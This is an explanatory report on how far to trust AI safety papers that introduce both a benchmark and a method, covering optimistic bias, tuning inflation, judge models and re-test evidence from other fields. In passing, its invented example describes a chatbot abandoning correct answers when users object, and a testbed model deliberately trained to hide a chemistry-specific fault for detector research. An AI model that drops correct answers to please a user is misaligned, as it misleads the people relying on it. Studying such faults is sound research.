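# AI safety papers that introduce a new benchmark and a new method together

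## What these papers are and why safety research produces them

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or data with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems or techniques. AI safety benchmarks mostly measure how often a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) does something harmful or unreliable, such as giving dangerous instructions or repeating a stereotype. Safety researchers also propose methods, which are procedures meant to make a model safer or to reveal something about it, such as a training technique or a lie detector. Some papers, called joint papers in this report, introduce both a benchmark and a method, and report that the method does well on the benchmark.

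The first result in a joint paper may be right, but it is hard to judge because nobody else has used the benchmark yet, so readers have no outside scores to compare it with. The same few people also chose the data, the scoring rule and the rival methods.

### An invented example

Suppose a team notices that a chatbot often drops a correct answer when the user objects to it. They build a benchmark of 500 test questions, each with a known answer and a scripted objection, and score a model by the share of questions on which it keeps the correct answer. An ordinary model scores 52%. Their method is to train the model on 3,000 practice conversations they have written, which raises its score to 88%.

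To show that 88% is a good score, the researchers compare it with two baselines, which are rival or simple methods run on the same benchmark. The first, a standing instruction telling the model to keep answers it has good grounds for, scores 61%. The second, an older training technique that somebody else published for a related fault, scores 67%. The paper reports a 21-point lead over the second baseline.

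Those numbers depend largely on how the team scored the replies and tuned each method. The model's replies are free text, so the team uses a second language model to decide whether the model kept its answer or hedged so much that it no longer gave one. This second model is the judge, meaning a model or person that scores outputs when nobody can check them against an exact answer. The team also tried 40 settings of its own method but ran the older one only once, with default settings. A method's tuning budget is the number of settings tried, together with the labour and compute used. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (2018) gives almost exactly this case, heavy tuning for the new method and default settings for the rivals, as an example of a biased comparison.

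If the team picked the best of its 40 settings by comparing scores on the 500 questions, those questions are no longer a held-out test, meaning data that played no part in developing or choosing the method. For a method whose true score is 80%, a test of 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. If all 40 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be roughly four points too high. In practice, the inflation is smaller because every setting is tested on the same questions, so the errors overlap. The team could avoid this problem by setting aside 200 questions for the final test.

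Later, a group that proposed neither method runs a neutral comparison of the two. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) uses a slightly stricter definition of neutral, which also asks for authors who are equally experienced with all the methods. If the group spends the same effort on each method and finds 80% for the new one and 76% for the older one, the lead has shrunk from 21 points to 4. The 17-point drop is an estimate of the optimistic bias, the amount by which a method looks better in its authors' evaluation than in neutral ones. "Independent re-test" is a broader term for any new evaluation by people other than the method's authors, on the same benchmark or another, even if those people have a rival method to promote.

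Suppose the team wants to know whether the fault can be detected from the model's internals. They deliberately train a copy of the model to drop correct answers about chemistry but no other subject. The copy is a testbed model, a model that researchers train or prompt to show a fault so that they can test methods for finding or fixing it.

### Four forms of joint paper

Papers that introduce a benchmark and a method together take at least four forms, and some make it easier than others to get a flattering result. Ranking the forms by this risk is a judgement about data and incentives rather than a measurement.

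The risk is greatest when a method's training data comes from the same source as the test. In the example, the same four people wrote the practice conversations and the test questions, probably with the same phrasing and the same idea of what an objection sounds like. A model could reach 88% by learning the team's style of objecting, and then fail with a user who objects differently. Holding out some of the questions hardly helps, since they have the same quirks. Researchers need data made by other people to tell whether the method works more generally or the model has only learned the team's style.

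Other papers start from a failure. The authors use a new benchmark to show that older methods fail under some condition, then present a method that fixes the problem. The evidence of failure can be very strong, because a counterexample is valid no matter who found it. But the comparison favors the new method, because the authors chose a test that the older methods fail and designed their own method to address that failure. Nobody has yet searched as hard for the new method's failures, and it may do worse than the older methods on the tasks those methods were meant for.

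When researchers release a testbed model together with a detector for its fault, they know which behaviour is faulty because they trained it in. This gives them clean labels and an accurate hit rate for the detector on that model. But deliberate training may leave traces that an accidental fault would not, and the detector may be picking up those traces. A 95% hit rate would then be correct for the testbed but nearly irrelevant to models in ordinary use, even if every step of the comparison was fair.

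The least worrying case is a method offered only as a strong starting baseline. Researchers who expect others to beat their method have little reason to put too little effort into the methods they compare it with. If anything, they may be tempted to offer a weak baseline, because it makes the benchmark look hard and is easy for later methods to beat. But any method can be called a baseline, so a paper that uses the word while advertising a large improvement in its abstract deserves the same suspicion as one that claims a winner.

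### How developers build, use and maintain safety benchmarks

Neither of two recent studies of safety benchmarking gives a figure for how many safety benchmarks are introduced together with a new method.

The larger is *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, in which Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) review 210 benchmarks. They searched machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics venues, plus preprints, for papers with "benchmark" and a safety term such as "alignment", "bias" or "red teaming" in the title or abstract. They coded the papers in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, at about 160 papers, then continued to 210 to make sure. The sample is broad but not exhaustive, and they ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

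Their published table has nine columns, but none shows whether a benchmark's paper also introduced a method. For instance, the WMDP paper proposed both a test of hazardous knowledge and a technique for removing that knowledge. Its row lists fixed data, pass/fail scoring and single-turn questions, but not the technique. The list also includes GPTFuzz, an automated generator of attack prompts that is closer to a method than to a set of questions. Someone could count the joint papers by checking whether each of the 210 papers also introduced a method. Until then, claims that joint papers are common rest on familiarity with the literature.

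Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) cover only risks that researchers already know and can trigger in predetermined ways. Most use fixed data (89%) and have pass/fail rates as the main or only measure (79%). Such tests are easy to run and make methods easy to compare, but a team that can see the questions during development can also easily tune its method to them. Nearly all the benchmarks (94%) include some acknowledgment of uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer, but the typical score is a single number without a confidence interval, so a small improvement may be noise. Only 34% include an explicit statement of which risks they leave out.

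The other study is much smaller. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026, four of whom worked in industry at the time. Most came from the researchers' own professional networks or had answered posts on social media. The developers hoped that others would use their benchmarks to measure progress, compare models and hold companies to account, but they did not know whether anyone used them for these purposes, or at all. Those in industry described their own safety testing as a mix of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), user logs and user feedback, with no use of published benchmarks.

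Of the five benchmark developers Li and colleagues interviewed, only one regularly updates his benchmark. He gives each dataset an estimated expiry date because he expects any question he publishes to end up in model developers' training data. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, citing cost and a lack of incentive. Five interviews are too few to establish how common this is, and Li and colleagues did not ask about methods introduced alongside the benchmarks. But if these answers are close to typical, then when the developers of a joint paper's benchmark move on and hear nothing back, the comparison they ran themselves may remain the only one.

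Outsiders who do want to check often cannot run a benchmark as released. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, tried to run 31 benchmarks on hallucination, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads), allowing up to four hours of setup and debugging for each. Their percentages work out at about 12 benchmarks that ran as released, nine that ran after repairs, three that never ran and seven that had no public code. Chu and colleagues point out that when users repair a benchmark in different ways, two papers can report scores on it that are not comparable.

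### Why researchers write them

The simplest reason safety papers introduce a benchmark and a method together is that a newly described risk has no measure yet. In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) write about statistics, where researchers test methods on simulated data, but their point also applies to AI safety. They say benchmarking "cannot begin from scratch" and needs at least two methods, one source of data and one measure of performance. Whoever first describes a fault in a language model may have none of these, and has to create a way to measure the fault before reporting results.

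Publication pressure also plays a part. According to *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018), a white paper on methods for sorting data into groups, researchers who propose a new method practically have to show that it beats competitors somewhere, or their paper will be hard to publish. A benchmark may also be hard to publish without a method that improves results on it, because the paper then presents a problem without a solution, but the evidence for this is thinner. Benchmark-only papers do get published, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a track for them.

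Another reason is that few people may understand a particular fault in the first months after someone describes it. They may all fit in one office, and those who can write good test questions will also be the ones with ideas for a fix. This can happen even though the field as a whole is large. Chu and colleagues count nearly 50,000 papers on language-model safety in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. The explanation is an inference about how research groups work and is not based on a survey.

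Teams probably also write their own benchmarks because other people's code is hard to run. A team that expects to spend an afternoon fixing someone else's broken scripts, and to end up with a test that only partly fits its problem, has a decent reason to write its own.

### The case against and the case for

The statistician Bradley Efron, whom Bartoš and colleagues quote, wrote that in comparing methods it is "easy to inadvertently cheat by choosing favorable examples". He added that people put less effort into the old standard than into the new challenger. This can happen without intent, because authors know their own method better than its rivals and so run the rivals worse. They also make dozens of small decisions about settings, exclusions and measures, and they can see which way each decision moves the result. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*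 (2022) raises the possibility that authors overfit their study designs to their methods and their methods to their study designs, so that the two suit each other better than they suit conditions outside the study. In papers that introduce a method, that method very often wins. In safety, a false win may lead a developer to rely on a safeguard that does not work.

The case for introducing a benchmark and a method together is just as strong. If no paper could do both, a new risk would have to wait for two separate groups to take an interest, which can take a long time. Bartoš and colleagues trace methods for correcting publication bias (the tendency of journals to favour positive results) back to 1984, and they single out a 2019 study as a rare example of a comprehensive comparison that didn't promote a new method. Including a method also helps readers judge the benchmark. If no method changes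 the score, they can't tell whether the problem is hard or the test is broken, and even a mediocre method that does change it helps settle the question. A method published with a benchmark may also be more likely to come in a form that others can run, since Chu and colleagues found public code for 87% of benchmark papers, compared with 44% of other papers on the same safety topics.

Bartoš and colleagues want to separate the two jobs, but they do not ask authors to stop testing their own methods. They treat such tests as early-phase research, useful for checking that a method works at all and finding the conditions under which it fails, and they leave the ranking of methods to later, neutral work. On that view, a joint paper can offer strong evidence that a fault exists and fair evidence that something can reduce it, but its ranking of the new method above its rivals is its weakest claim.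 Specialists mostly read such papers this way already, while people who come to the literature to choose a method are more likely to take the ranking at face value.

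## How far to discount the first reported win

The most direct evidence for how far to discount the ranking in a joint paper is how often methods that won in the papers introducing them also win when other people run the comparison. Researchers have counted this, or something close to it, in genetics and in the study of unbalanced data, but apparently not in AI safety.

### The same two methods, compared again by other people

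Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, followed pairs of methods for cleaning raw genetic data before analysis. The data come from a chip that measures methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, at about 450,000 places in the human genome. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods. A paper that proposes a new one usually compares it with older ones, so the same two methods are often compared in several papers.

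Suppose a team publishes method B and reports that it beats an existing method, A. Later, another team publishes method C and tests it against both. The second team wants C to win but has no obvious stake in whether B beats A, so Buchka and colleagues treat its result for A against B as neutral. They also include comparison studies that propose no method.

A study of 27 papers found 19 pairs of an older and a newer method. In the papers introducing the newer method, it beat the older one in 18 of the 19 comparisons (94.7%). In 77 later neutral comparisons of the same pairs, it won 49.5 (64.3%), counting a tie as half a win.

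Buchka and colleagues followed the same pairs of methods across both sets of papers, so scientific progress cannot explain the 30-point fall in the newer method's win rate. If it made no difference who ran the test, the newer method in each pair should win about as often in either set. Had they compared only the overall win rates of new methods, the fall could have come from stronger rivals in the neutral papers, or from newer methods in one set being a bigger advance on the older ones.

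Unfair comparisons may not explain the whole fall. A team whose method loses may never publish it, so the papers that introduce methods probably contain a surplus of lucky results, which later studies can't be expected to repeat. The cause hardly matters to someone choosing a method, since a lucky win needs discounting as much as a biased one. Finding the cause requires a different kind of study, such as the experiment in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, which swaps study designs between papers.

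The neutral rate is also well above the 50% expected if newer methods were no better than older ones. Buchka and colleagues take this as a sign of real progress alongside the bias. It therefore makes sense to discount a first reported win heavily, but far from completely.

Many of the papers contain several sub-studies that test different aspects of the problem. Buchka and colleagues also counted these individually, including those that covered only some of a paper's methods, which gave them 28 pairs. The newer method won 83.2% of the sub-studies in introducing papers (136.5 of 164) and 61.2% of those in neutral papers (408.5 of 667). The gap shrinks to 22 points, mainly because authors report more losses in their detailed results than in their overall verdicts. Reading a paper's full tables instead of its abstract therefore probably removes part of the bias.

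These figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. Buchka and colleagues meant the study as an illustration, and they neither searched the literature systematically nor assessed the quality of the papers. The person who coded the results knew which papers were introducing a method, expected those to be optimistic, and sometimes had to judge the winner from a blurred graph. Narrow wins counted the same as large ones. The same methods and papers also recur in the data, so the comparisons are not independent, and Buchka and colleagues could not calculate confidence intervals. Even if all 77 neutral comparisons had been independent, the 64.3% would have a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, and the overlaps probably make the real uncertainty larger.

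### Literatures in which nearly every new method wins

An older survey shows how rarely authors report that their own method lost. In *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) searched seven journals from 2010 to 2012 for articles on supervised classification (training a program to sort cases into known categories) and found 55 that compared at least two methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none of the 43 concluded that its method was worse than existing ones. The other 12 compared only existing methods, and five of those named no clear winner.

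The record of 43 out of 43 sounds worse than it is, because only a little over a third of the papers claimed that the new method was better across the board. Others claimed similar accuracy with some extra advantage, such as speed, and the rest said only that the method performed about as well as its rivals. Boulesteix and colleagues admit that this sorting was highly subjective, and they chose the journals and the topic by hand, so the pattern may differ elsewhere. Still, "competitive with existing methods" seems to be about the least favourable verdict authors in this field published on their own methods, and readers should take it that way.

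A record like this can arise without anyone cheating. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that all try the same idea, which does not work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a good result by chance, and the tenth adjusts the method until it wins on the data at hand. Two favourable papers appear, and a reader could easily mistake them for independent confirmation. Boulesteix and colleagues call the story a caricature, and note that real cases are hard to document because the failures go unpublished.

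But they also give a reason why, in the genetic data, the newer method may be better somewhat more often than its neutral win rate of 64.3%. A team introducing method C may run A and B carelessly, since neither is the point of its paper. If the carelessness affects A and B about equally, it adds noise and pulls the neutral win rate towards 50%.

The most detailed count comes from *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for unbalanced data, where the cases of interest, such as fraudulent payments, are rare. A program trained on such data can score well by ignoring the rare cases. SMOTE, a technique from 2002, counters this by adding artificial rare cases, and researchers have since proposed many variants and rivals. The review examined 69 studies that propose a method, and 68 of them report that their own method is the best overall. Of those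 68, 41 mention some exception and 27 mention none. A method that comes top in one study ranks below the new proposal in every later study that includes it. This pattern could reflect steady progress, but it would also appear if the winner depended only on who wrote the paper.

The one exception is a preprint by Yadav and Vijay, who found their method no better than simple remedies such as giving the rare cases more weight in training. They were also the only ones to preregister their protocol, meaning they committed to a plan for running and judging the test before seeing any results. One paper is not enough to conclude that registration produces honest results, since people willing to register a protocol may also be unusually willing to publish a disappointing result.

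Intharah and colleagues selected the papers themselves and favoured highly cited ones. Their collection includes only 52 of the 3,097 papers that passed the screening in their wider search, and covers recent years thinly. AI agents coded the papers under written rules, and the human authors checked samples of the coding. With a count of 68 out of 69, a few coding errors would not change the overall result, but it may not hold for the field as a whole.

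### Did the authors rig the data?

The detailed scores in the SMOTE papers are less one-sided than the verdicts. In 29 papers, the authors print scores for both their method and plain SMOTE on each dataset, which gives 1,511 comparisons. The proposed method wins 1,102, loses 293 and ties 100, and the other 16 have no score printed as a number. SMOTE wins at least once in 24 of the 29 papers. Among comparisons with a winner, the proposed method wins 79.0% (95% interval 73.3% to 84.5%). This is close to the 83.2% that Buchka and colleagues found for sub-studies in introducing papers, although the two fields have little in common.

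The proposed methods' advantage also depends on the measure. On AUC, which reflects how well a program ranks rare cases above ordinary ones, they win 307 comparisons and lose 62. On precision, the share of flagged cases that are rare, they win only 62 and lose 47.

Authors in this field often alter their datasets, for instance by merging categories or deleting rare cases to make the problem harder, and some generate artificial data from scratch. Intharah and colleagues also tested whether authors do this to favor their own methods, in which case those methods should win more often on such data. They won less often: 75.3% of decided comparisons on modified or generated data (368 of 489), compared with 80.1% on original data. In the 12 papers that used both kinds, the odds of a win on modified or generated data were about half the odds on original data.

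This counts against the idea that home-made data automatically inflate results, which is probably a critic's first objection to a joint paper. The evidence is fairly weak, because Intharah and colleagues tallied the wins before they fixed any hypothesis. When they counted each dataset once, instead of once for every measure, the difference could have been due to chance. The safest reading is that they found no sign that modified data inflate results. It would be a stretch to say that modifying data makes a test stricter.

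There are also two reasons why the finding may not clear a joint paper of suspicion. First, altering a public dataset gives researchers much less freedom than writing a whole benchmark. Second, the comparison cannot detect whether researchers picked favourable datasets from the many available and left them unaltered, because doing so would raise the 80.1%. Intharah and colleagues are more worried about how researchers choose settings. In 35 of 71 studies, the settings were chosen by looking at results on the evaluation data.

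### How much of the lead remains

These win rates don't measure the size of the lead, which matters more to someone deciding whether to adopt a method. The leads of SMOTE variants shrink a great deal in independent tests. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark in which Kovács ran 85 methods on 104 datasets with four learning algorithms. With each algorithm, the best method beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009 in average AUC, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

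Intharah and colleagues then ran nine of the simpler variants themselves, using two strong learning algorithms. The median difference from SMOTE was at most 0.002 for every variant on both measures of ranking. The original papers for two of these variants, RSMOTE and FW-SMOTE, had reported median gains of 0.021 and 0.018, though on measures of their own choosing. Intharah and colleagues failed to reproduce the original results for RSMOTE, though their runs matched the RSMOTE paper's figures for plain SMOTE. They saw the gain for FW-SMOTE only when they chose its settings on the test data.

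They had to write their own code for both methods, so they may have missed some detail that the originals depended on. A strong algorithm also leaves less room for any variant to help, so a gain could be real with weaker algorithms and vanish here. The variants with the largest reported gains were not among the nine, because they were too complex or discarded some of the original data. With those reservations, the SMOTE results suggest discounting the size of a reported lead more heavily than the claim about which method is better.

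### What a reported win should do to a reader's belief

If nearly every paper reports a win, one more reported win is weak evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how weak. The numbers in this example are made up for illustration.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a new method is better than its main rival, meaning that it would win a large and fair comparison. Suppose also that the authors of a better method always report a win, and that the authors of a worse one do so 90% of the time. After seeing a reported win, the probability that the method is better is:

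(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.60 / 0.96 = 62.5%

Suppose 60 of 100 papers introduce a better method, and all 60 report a win. The other 40 introduce a worse method, but 36 of them also report a win. Of the 96 papers that report a win, 60 have a better method, or 62.5%. A reported win therefore raises the probability that a paper's method is better only from 60% to 62.5%.

The result depends heavily on how often a worse method is reported as the winner. The table varies that rate and holds the other two assumptions fixed.

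| How often a worse method gets a reported win | Chance that a reported winner is better |
|---|---|
| 90% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 88% |
| 5% | 97% |

A paper with a registered protocol, properly tuned competing methods and a held-out test might belong in the lower rows. Nobody has measured where such papers fall, but this possibility is why the details of a comparison deserve more attention than its outcome.

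The starting figure of 60% is roughly in line with the neutral win rates of 61% and 64% in the genetic data. Nearly all the methods behind those rates had already won in their own papers, so the rates are closer to the estimate after a reported win than to the one before it. Using them as a starting point causes little error here, because a reported win adds only 2.5 points. A reader who starts at 30%, perhaps because similar ideas have failed before, ends up at about 32%. The starting belief therefore matters far more than the reported win, and checking how similar methods have fared is a better use of time than rereading the results section.

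A reported loss is much more informative than a reported win. In the example, only four papers in 100 fail to report a win, and all four introduce a worse method. Real comparisons are noisier, so a better method will sometimes lose, but authors who say their method did not help are usually worth believing.

The example also gives every win the same weight, but a big lead should count for more than a small one. In the invented chatbot study, the new method beat the older technique by 21 points. Few worse methods could lead by that much through luck or a favourable choice of settings, so the 90% figure would be too high. With a lead that large, chance is less of a concern than whether the training data and the test came from the same source.

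### What carries over to AI safety

A search of preprints from June 2025 onward found no count of how often AI safety methods keep winning once other people test them, though an older count may exist. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI systems can do, names two earlier audits as the most similar to it. One is the 2024 Safetywashing audit by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, which compares claims about safety with the evidence behind them. The other is a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, which recommends eight improvements to benchmark design. Neither follows methods from their first win into later comparisons.

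Such a count may have few re-tests to include. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that independent replications are uncommon in mainstream AI and that researchers have little incentive to break published results. It argues that safety results should stay provisional until other teams have seriously tried to overturn them, but it gives no figures on how many would survive.

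Another obstacle is that two papers may measure different things. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) cites work by Chouldechova and colleagues on attack success rates, the share of attempts that get a model to misbehave. They found that comparisons across systems were often not like for like, and that reported differences often came from how researchers measured success rather than from how good the attacks were. Anyone counting wins in AI safety would have to exclude such cases first.

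The bias very probably runs in the same direction in AI safety. Safety researchers face the same pressures as researchers in these other fields, and working on safety has no obvious way of protecting them. It seems likely that nearly all joint papers also report a win, though this hasn't been counted. If they do, a win alone should change a reader's opinion about as little as it does in the example.

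These figures do not carry over to joint papers, and it is unclear which way they would shift. In the genetic and SMOTE literatures, researchers mostly tested their methods on problems that others had already defined, whereas the team behind a joint paper also builds the test, which leaves more room for bias. But a new method for cleaning genetic data has to beat rivals designed for that job, while a newly described fault in a language model may have no such rivals. The first method aimed at that fault could easily be better than the alternatives, so a starting belief of 60% might be too low.

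A safety method also has to cope with new models and with attackers who adapt to the method, whereas a method for cleaning the output of a particular chip will process much the same kind of data years later. If a safety method loses a later comparison, its original result may have been fair but gone out of date. A re-test that included the original models would help show whether the result was unfair or just outdated.

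Finally, these counts all compare two methods, but a developer may only want to know whether a method is better than nothing. In the chatbot example, the new method could fall behind the older one in a neutral comparison and still score well above the untrained model's 52%. It is reasonable to discount a claim that a method beats doing nothing less heavily, but the SMOTE literature shows that such claims need checking too. Kovács found that SMOTE clearly improved average results with all four of his algorithms. With a decision tree, for example, it raised AUC from 0.812 to 0.881. But when Intharah and colleagues used stronger algorithms, leaving the data unchanged gave the same median result as SMOTE on both measures of ranking.

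## Checking how the benchmark was built

A reader can form a starting belief from win rates in other fields, but has to look at how the authors built the benchmark to tell a careful joint paper from a careless one.

Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, list 44 practices that can inflate a result or stop others from checking it, and mark 26 of them as plausibly accidental. They partly blame a publication system in which the people who design a method also have to certify that it is the best. They don't estimate how common any of the practices are. Their list mostly concerns public benchmarks, which give researchers less freedom than a benchmark they build themselves.

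### Where the items come from and which ones survive

The mix of items in a benchmark can decide the winner even if every score is correct. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked more than 55 models using different selections of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a widely used language test. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were nearly 60 different top-three rankings. Many of the models were variants of one design, so a large lead would probably be harder to overturn.

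In fields without an established benchmark, such as recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products), researchers choose their own tasks and measures, and may inadvertently fit them to their model. Dehghani and colleagues call this "rigging the lottery". The same could happen with a newly described fault in a language model, which also has no established benchmark.

In the invented chatbot study, for example, the team might have written every objection as a flat contradiction and included none where the user cites a made-up textbook. A reader should look for an account of who wrote the items, when, and which kinds they left out. If the team reports a score for each kind of item and its method wins on every kind, changing the mix of those kinds cannot reverse the ranking, but adding a kind the team never thought of could.

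Authors then throw items away, usually for good reasons, such as ambiguity. A common filter keeps only the items that an existing model fails. But if the model's answers vary between runs, some of those failures were bad luck, and its score will rise on a second run without any real improvement. In an extreme case, a model has a 50% chance of getting any question right. The authors run it once, keep the questions it failed, and report a baseline of 0%. A method that does nothing will then score about 50%. Rerunning the baseline after filtering removes this error, so it is worth checking that the authors did this.

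Filtering can also bias the comparison between two methods if the authors keep items because the older method fails on them. Leech and colleagues use the term "subset hacking" for deliberately changing the subset until one's own method wins, but a team that only wants a challenging test may end up with much the same subset. Filtering doesn't prove bias, and in the SMOTE literature authors won no more often on data they had modified. Still, the paper should give the number of items before and after each filter and name the model that did the filtering. Scores on the discarded items would show whether the filter favored one method, and authors nearly always still have those items.

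### When a language model writes the questions

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do better on benchmarks they wrote themselves. Seven models each wrote questions and answers for a maths benchmark and a language benchmark, and all seven took every test. Some models write harder questions than others, so Yuan and colleagues divided each model's score by the average score of the seven on the same test. They did the same for two benchmarks whose answers humans had checked. They measured bias as the difference between a model's relative score on its own benchmark and its relative score on a human-checked one.

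On average, a model's relative score was 0.103 higher on maths questions it had written and 0.058 higher on language questions it had written. If the average score on a test is 60%, a bias of 0.103 is worth about six percentage points. Yuan and colleagues attribute about 67% of the bias in maths and 80% in language to mistakes in the answer key. A model that gets an answer wrong when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, and so gets credit for it. They attribute the rest to topics and wording that suit the model. Some models did relatively worse on generated tests than on the human ones because, according to Yuan and colleagues, the human benchmarks were already in their training data.

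Most comparisons in joint papers run both methods on the same underlying model, so a bias of this kind raises both scores and largely cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if only one method draws on the model that wrote the test, for example by training on that model's answers. Readers should therefore check whether the same model was used to make both the benchmark and the method. Wrong answers in the key cause most of the bias, so the easiest remedy is to have people check a random sample of the key. Yuan and colleagues propose instead having several models reword and check each other's questions. This raised the correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833, but the result comes from the same paper that defined the bias, so it also needs an independent re-test.

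If one prompt to one model produced both the 3,000 practice conversations and the 500 test questions, the two sets will share a style, and some test questions will be near copies of practice ones. Near copies also occur in data that no model generated. Leech and colleagues cite two standard picture collections in which 3.3% and 10% of the test images have near-duplicates in the training set. A search for exact matches will miss a question in which only the names have changed, so authors need to search by meaning. They should also print the prompts they used so that readers can compare them.

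If nobody else has written suitable questions, the authors can hold back whole categories from training. For instance, they can train on objections about history and science and test on objections about law. This is weaker evidence than a test on other people's questions, because the law questions still have the generator's style.

### The metric and the judge

A metric can favor a method by measuring only the kind of error that the method reduces. In the chatbot study, a model that never changes its answer would score 100% but be useless to a user who has spotted a real mistake. A reader should look for a second measure that catches the opposite error, such as how often the model changes a wrong answer when the user corrects it. If there isn't one, the method may just have replaced one kind of error with the other.

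Some metrics cannot score certain competing methods. *PokeMQA* (2023), a paper about changing facts in language models, introduced a metric that gives credit only if every intermediate step of the model's reasoning is correct. This is reasonable because a model can reach the right answer through incorrect steps. But the metric works only for methods that split a question into steps, as PokeMQA's does, so a method that answers the question directly cannot be scored.

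Even when researchers agree on a metric, the score depends on the program that computes it. Leech and colleagues mention that Llama-65B scored about 30% lower on a well-known exam benchmark with one evaluation program than with two others, because of very small differences in prompt formatting. Authors can settle most doubts about scoring by releasing the raw outputs so that anyone can rescore them with another rule.

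If a language model is the judge, the main question is whether the method also used that model. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier findings that models acting as judges tend to give their own text higher scores. A method trained on text from the judge model could benefit from this bias. The risk is greater if training also used the judge's scores, because the method may then have learned features that the judge scores highly, such as a confident tone.

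Authors often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with human raters, but the overall rate can hide a large bias. Suppose the judge scores 500 replies from each of two methods and agrees with people on 95% of them, leaving 50 disagreements. If all 50 are replies from the new method that the judge passed and people would have failed, the new method's score is ten points too high, while the older method's score is correct. The paper should therefore give the agreement rate for each method separately. To find out whether the judge favors one method, people who don't know which method produced which reply could score a random sample from both.

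### Models, settings and the decision to stop

Authors usually develop a method on one or two models and add a few more for the paper. By then their prompts and settings suit the first models. They can also easily drop a model on which the method failed, dismissing it as too small or too old to matter. A reader should find out which models the authors used in development and give more weight to the results on the others. Results on a model released after the paper would be better still, because the authors could not have tuned the published method to it.

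The next problem is choosing settings by their test scores, as about half of the SMOTE studies did. Its effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a team tries ten variants of a method on 500 items, and each variant has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2.05 points

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will look about 1.54 × 2.05 = 3.2 points better than it is.

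In practice the errors overlap, as in the invented chatbot study, because all ten variants are tested on the same items. If the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The table gives the inflation in percentage points for 500 items at 70% accuracy.

| Equally good variants tried | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
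| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

Readers can estimate the correlation if the authors release results for each item. Suppose that on 60 of the 500 items, one of two typical variants is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √60 / 500, or about 1.55 percentage points. Dividing this by √2 and multiplying by 1.54 shows that the best of ten scores is inflated by about 1.7 points.

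This kind of selection could produce a lead of two or three points without any real improvement. The calculation assumes that the variants are equally good, which is close to the worst case. If one variant is far better than the rest, the team would have picked it anyway, and its score is barely inflated. But authors rarely count every variant. A team that tried ten settings, four prompts and three scoring rules had 120 combinations to choose from. Leech and colleagues cite an extreme case where keeping the best of 10,000 random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements in training) gave a spurious gain of 1.82% on a large image benchmark.

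Choosing when to stop is also a form of selection. A team looks for bugs, rewrites prompts and rechecks doubtful test items while its method is losing, then writes the paper once the method is winning. Each change may be an honest improvement, but the work ends when the scores are favourable. Leech and colleagues use the term "over-hyping" for going back to tuning after seeing test results. Readers can look for the date the team froze the test, a count of how often they ran it, and a public code history that shows whether items changed after the first results.

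New items, written the same way after the authors have stopped changing the method, would give a score unaffected by this selection. But a small set isn't enough to measure how large the inflation was. With 200 new items and 70% accuracy, the standard error of the new score is 3.2 points, and that of the difference between the old and new scores is about 3.8, so a fall of three points could easily be due to chance.

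### Knowledge editing: a benchmark, its repair and an audit

Knowledge editing means changing individual facts in a trained model without retraining it, for example after a country gets a new leader. It only borders on safety, since much of the work aims to keep models up to date. But its best-known benchmark is useful here because several teams have inspected it closely and published their findings.

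*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced the MQuAKE benchmark and a method called MeLLo. *MQuAKE* argues that earlier tests of model editing mainly checked the edited fact itself. If a model is edited to say that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister, its answer about who is married to the prime minister should change too. The benchmark therefore uses multi-hop questions, which take two to four facts to answer. Existing methods did badly on them. According to the first version of *MQuAKE*, a small open model called GPT-J could answer 43.4% of the questions before editing. After ROME, a method that rewrites part of the model's weights, had changed the facts, it could answer only 7.6%.

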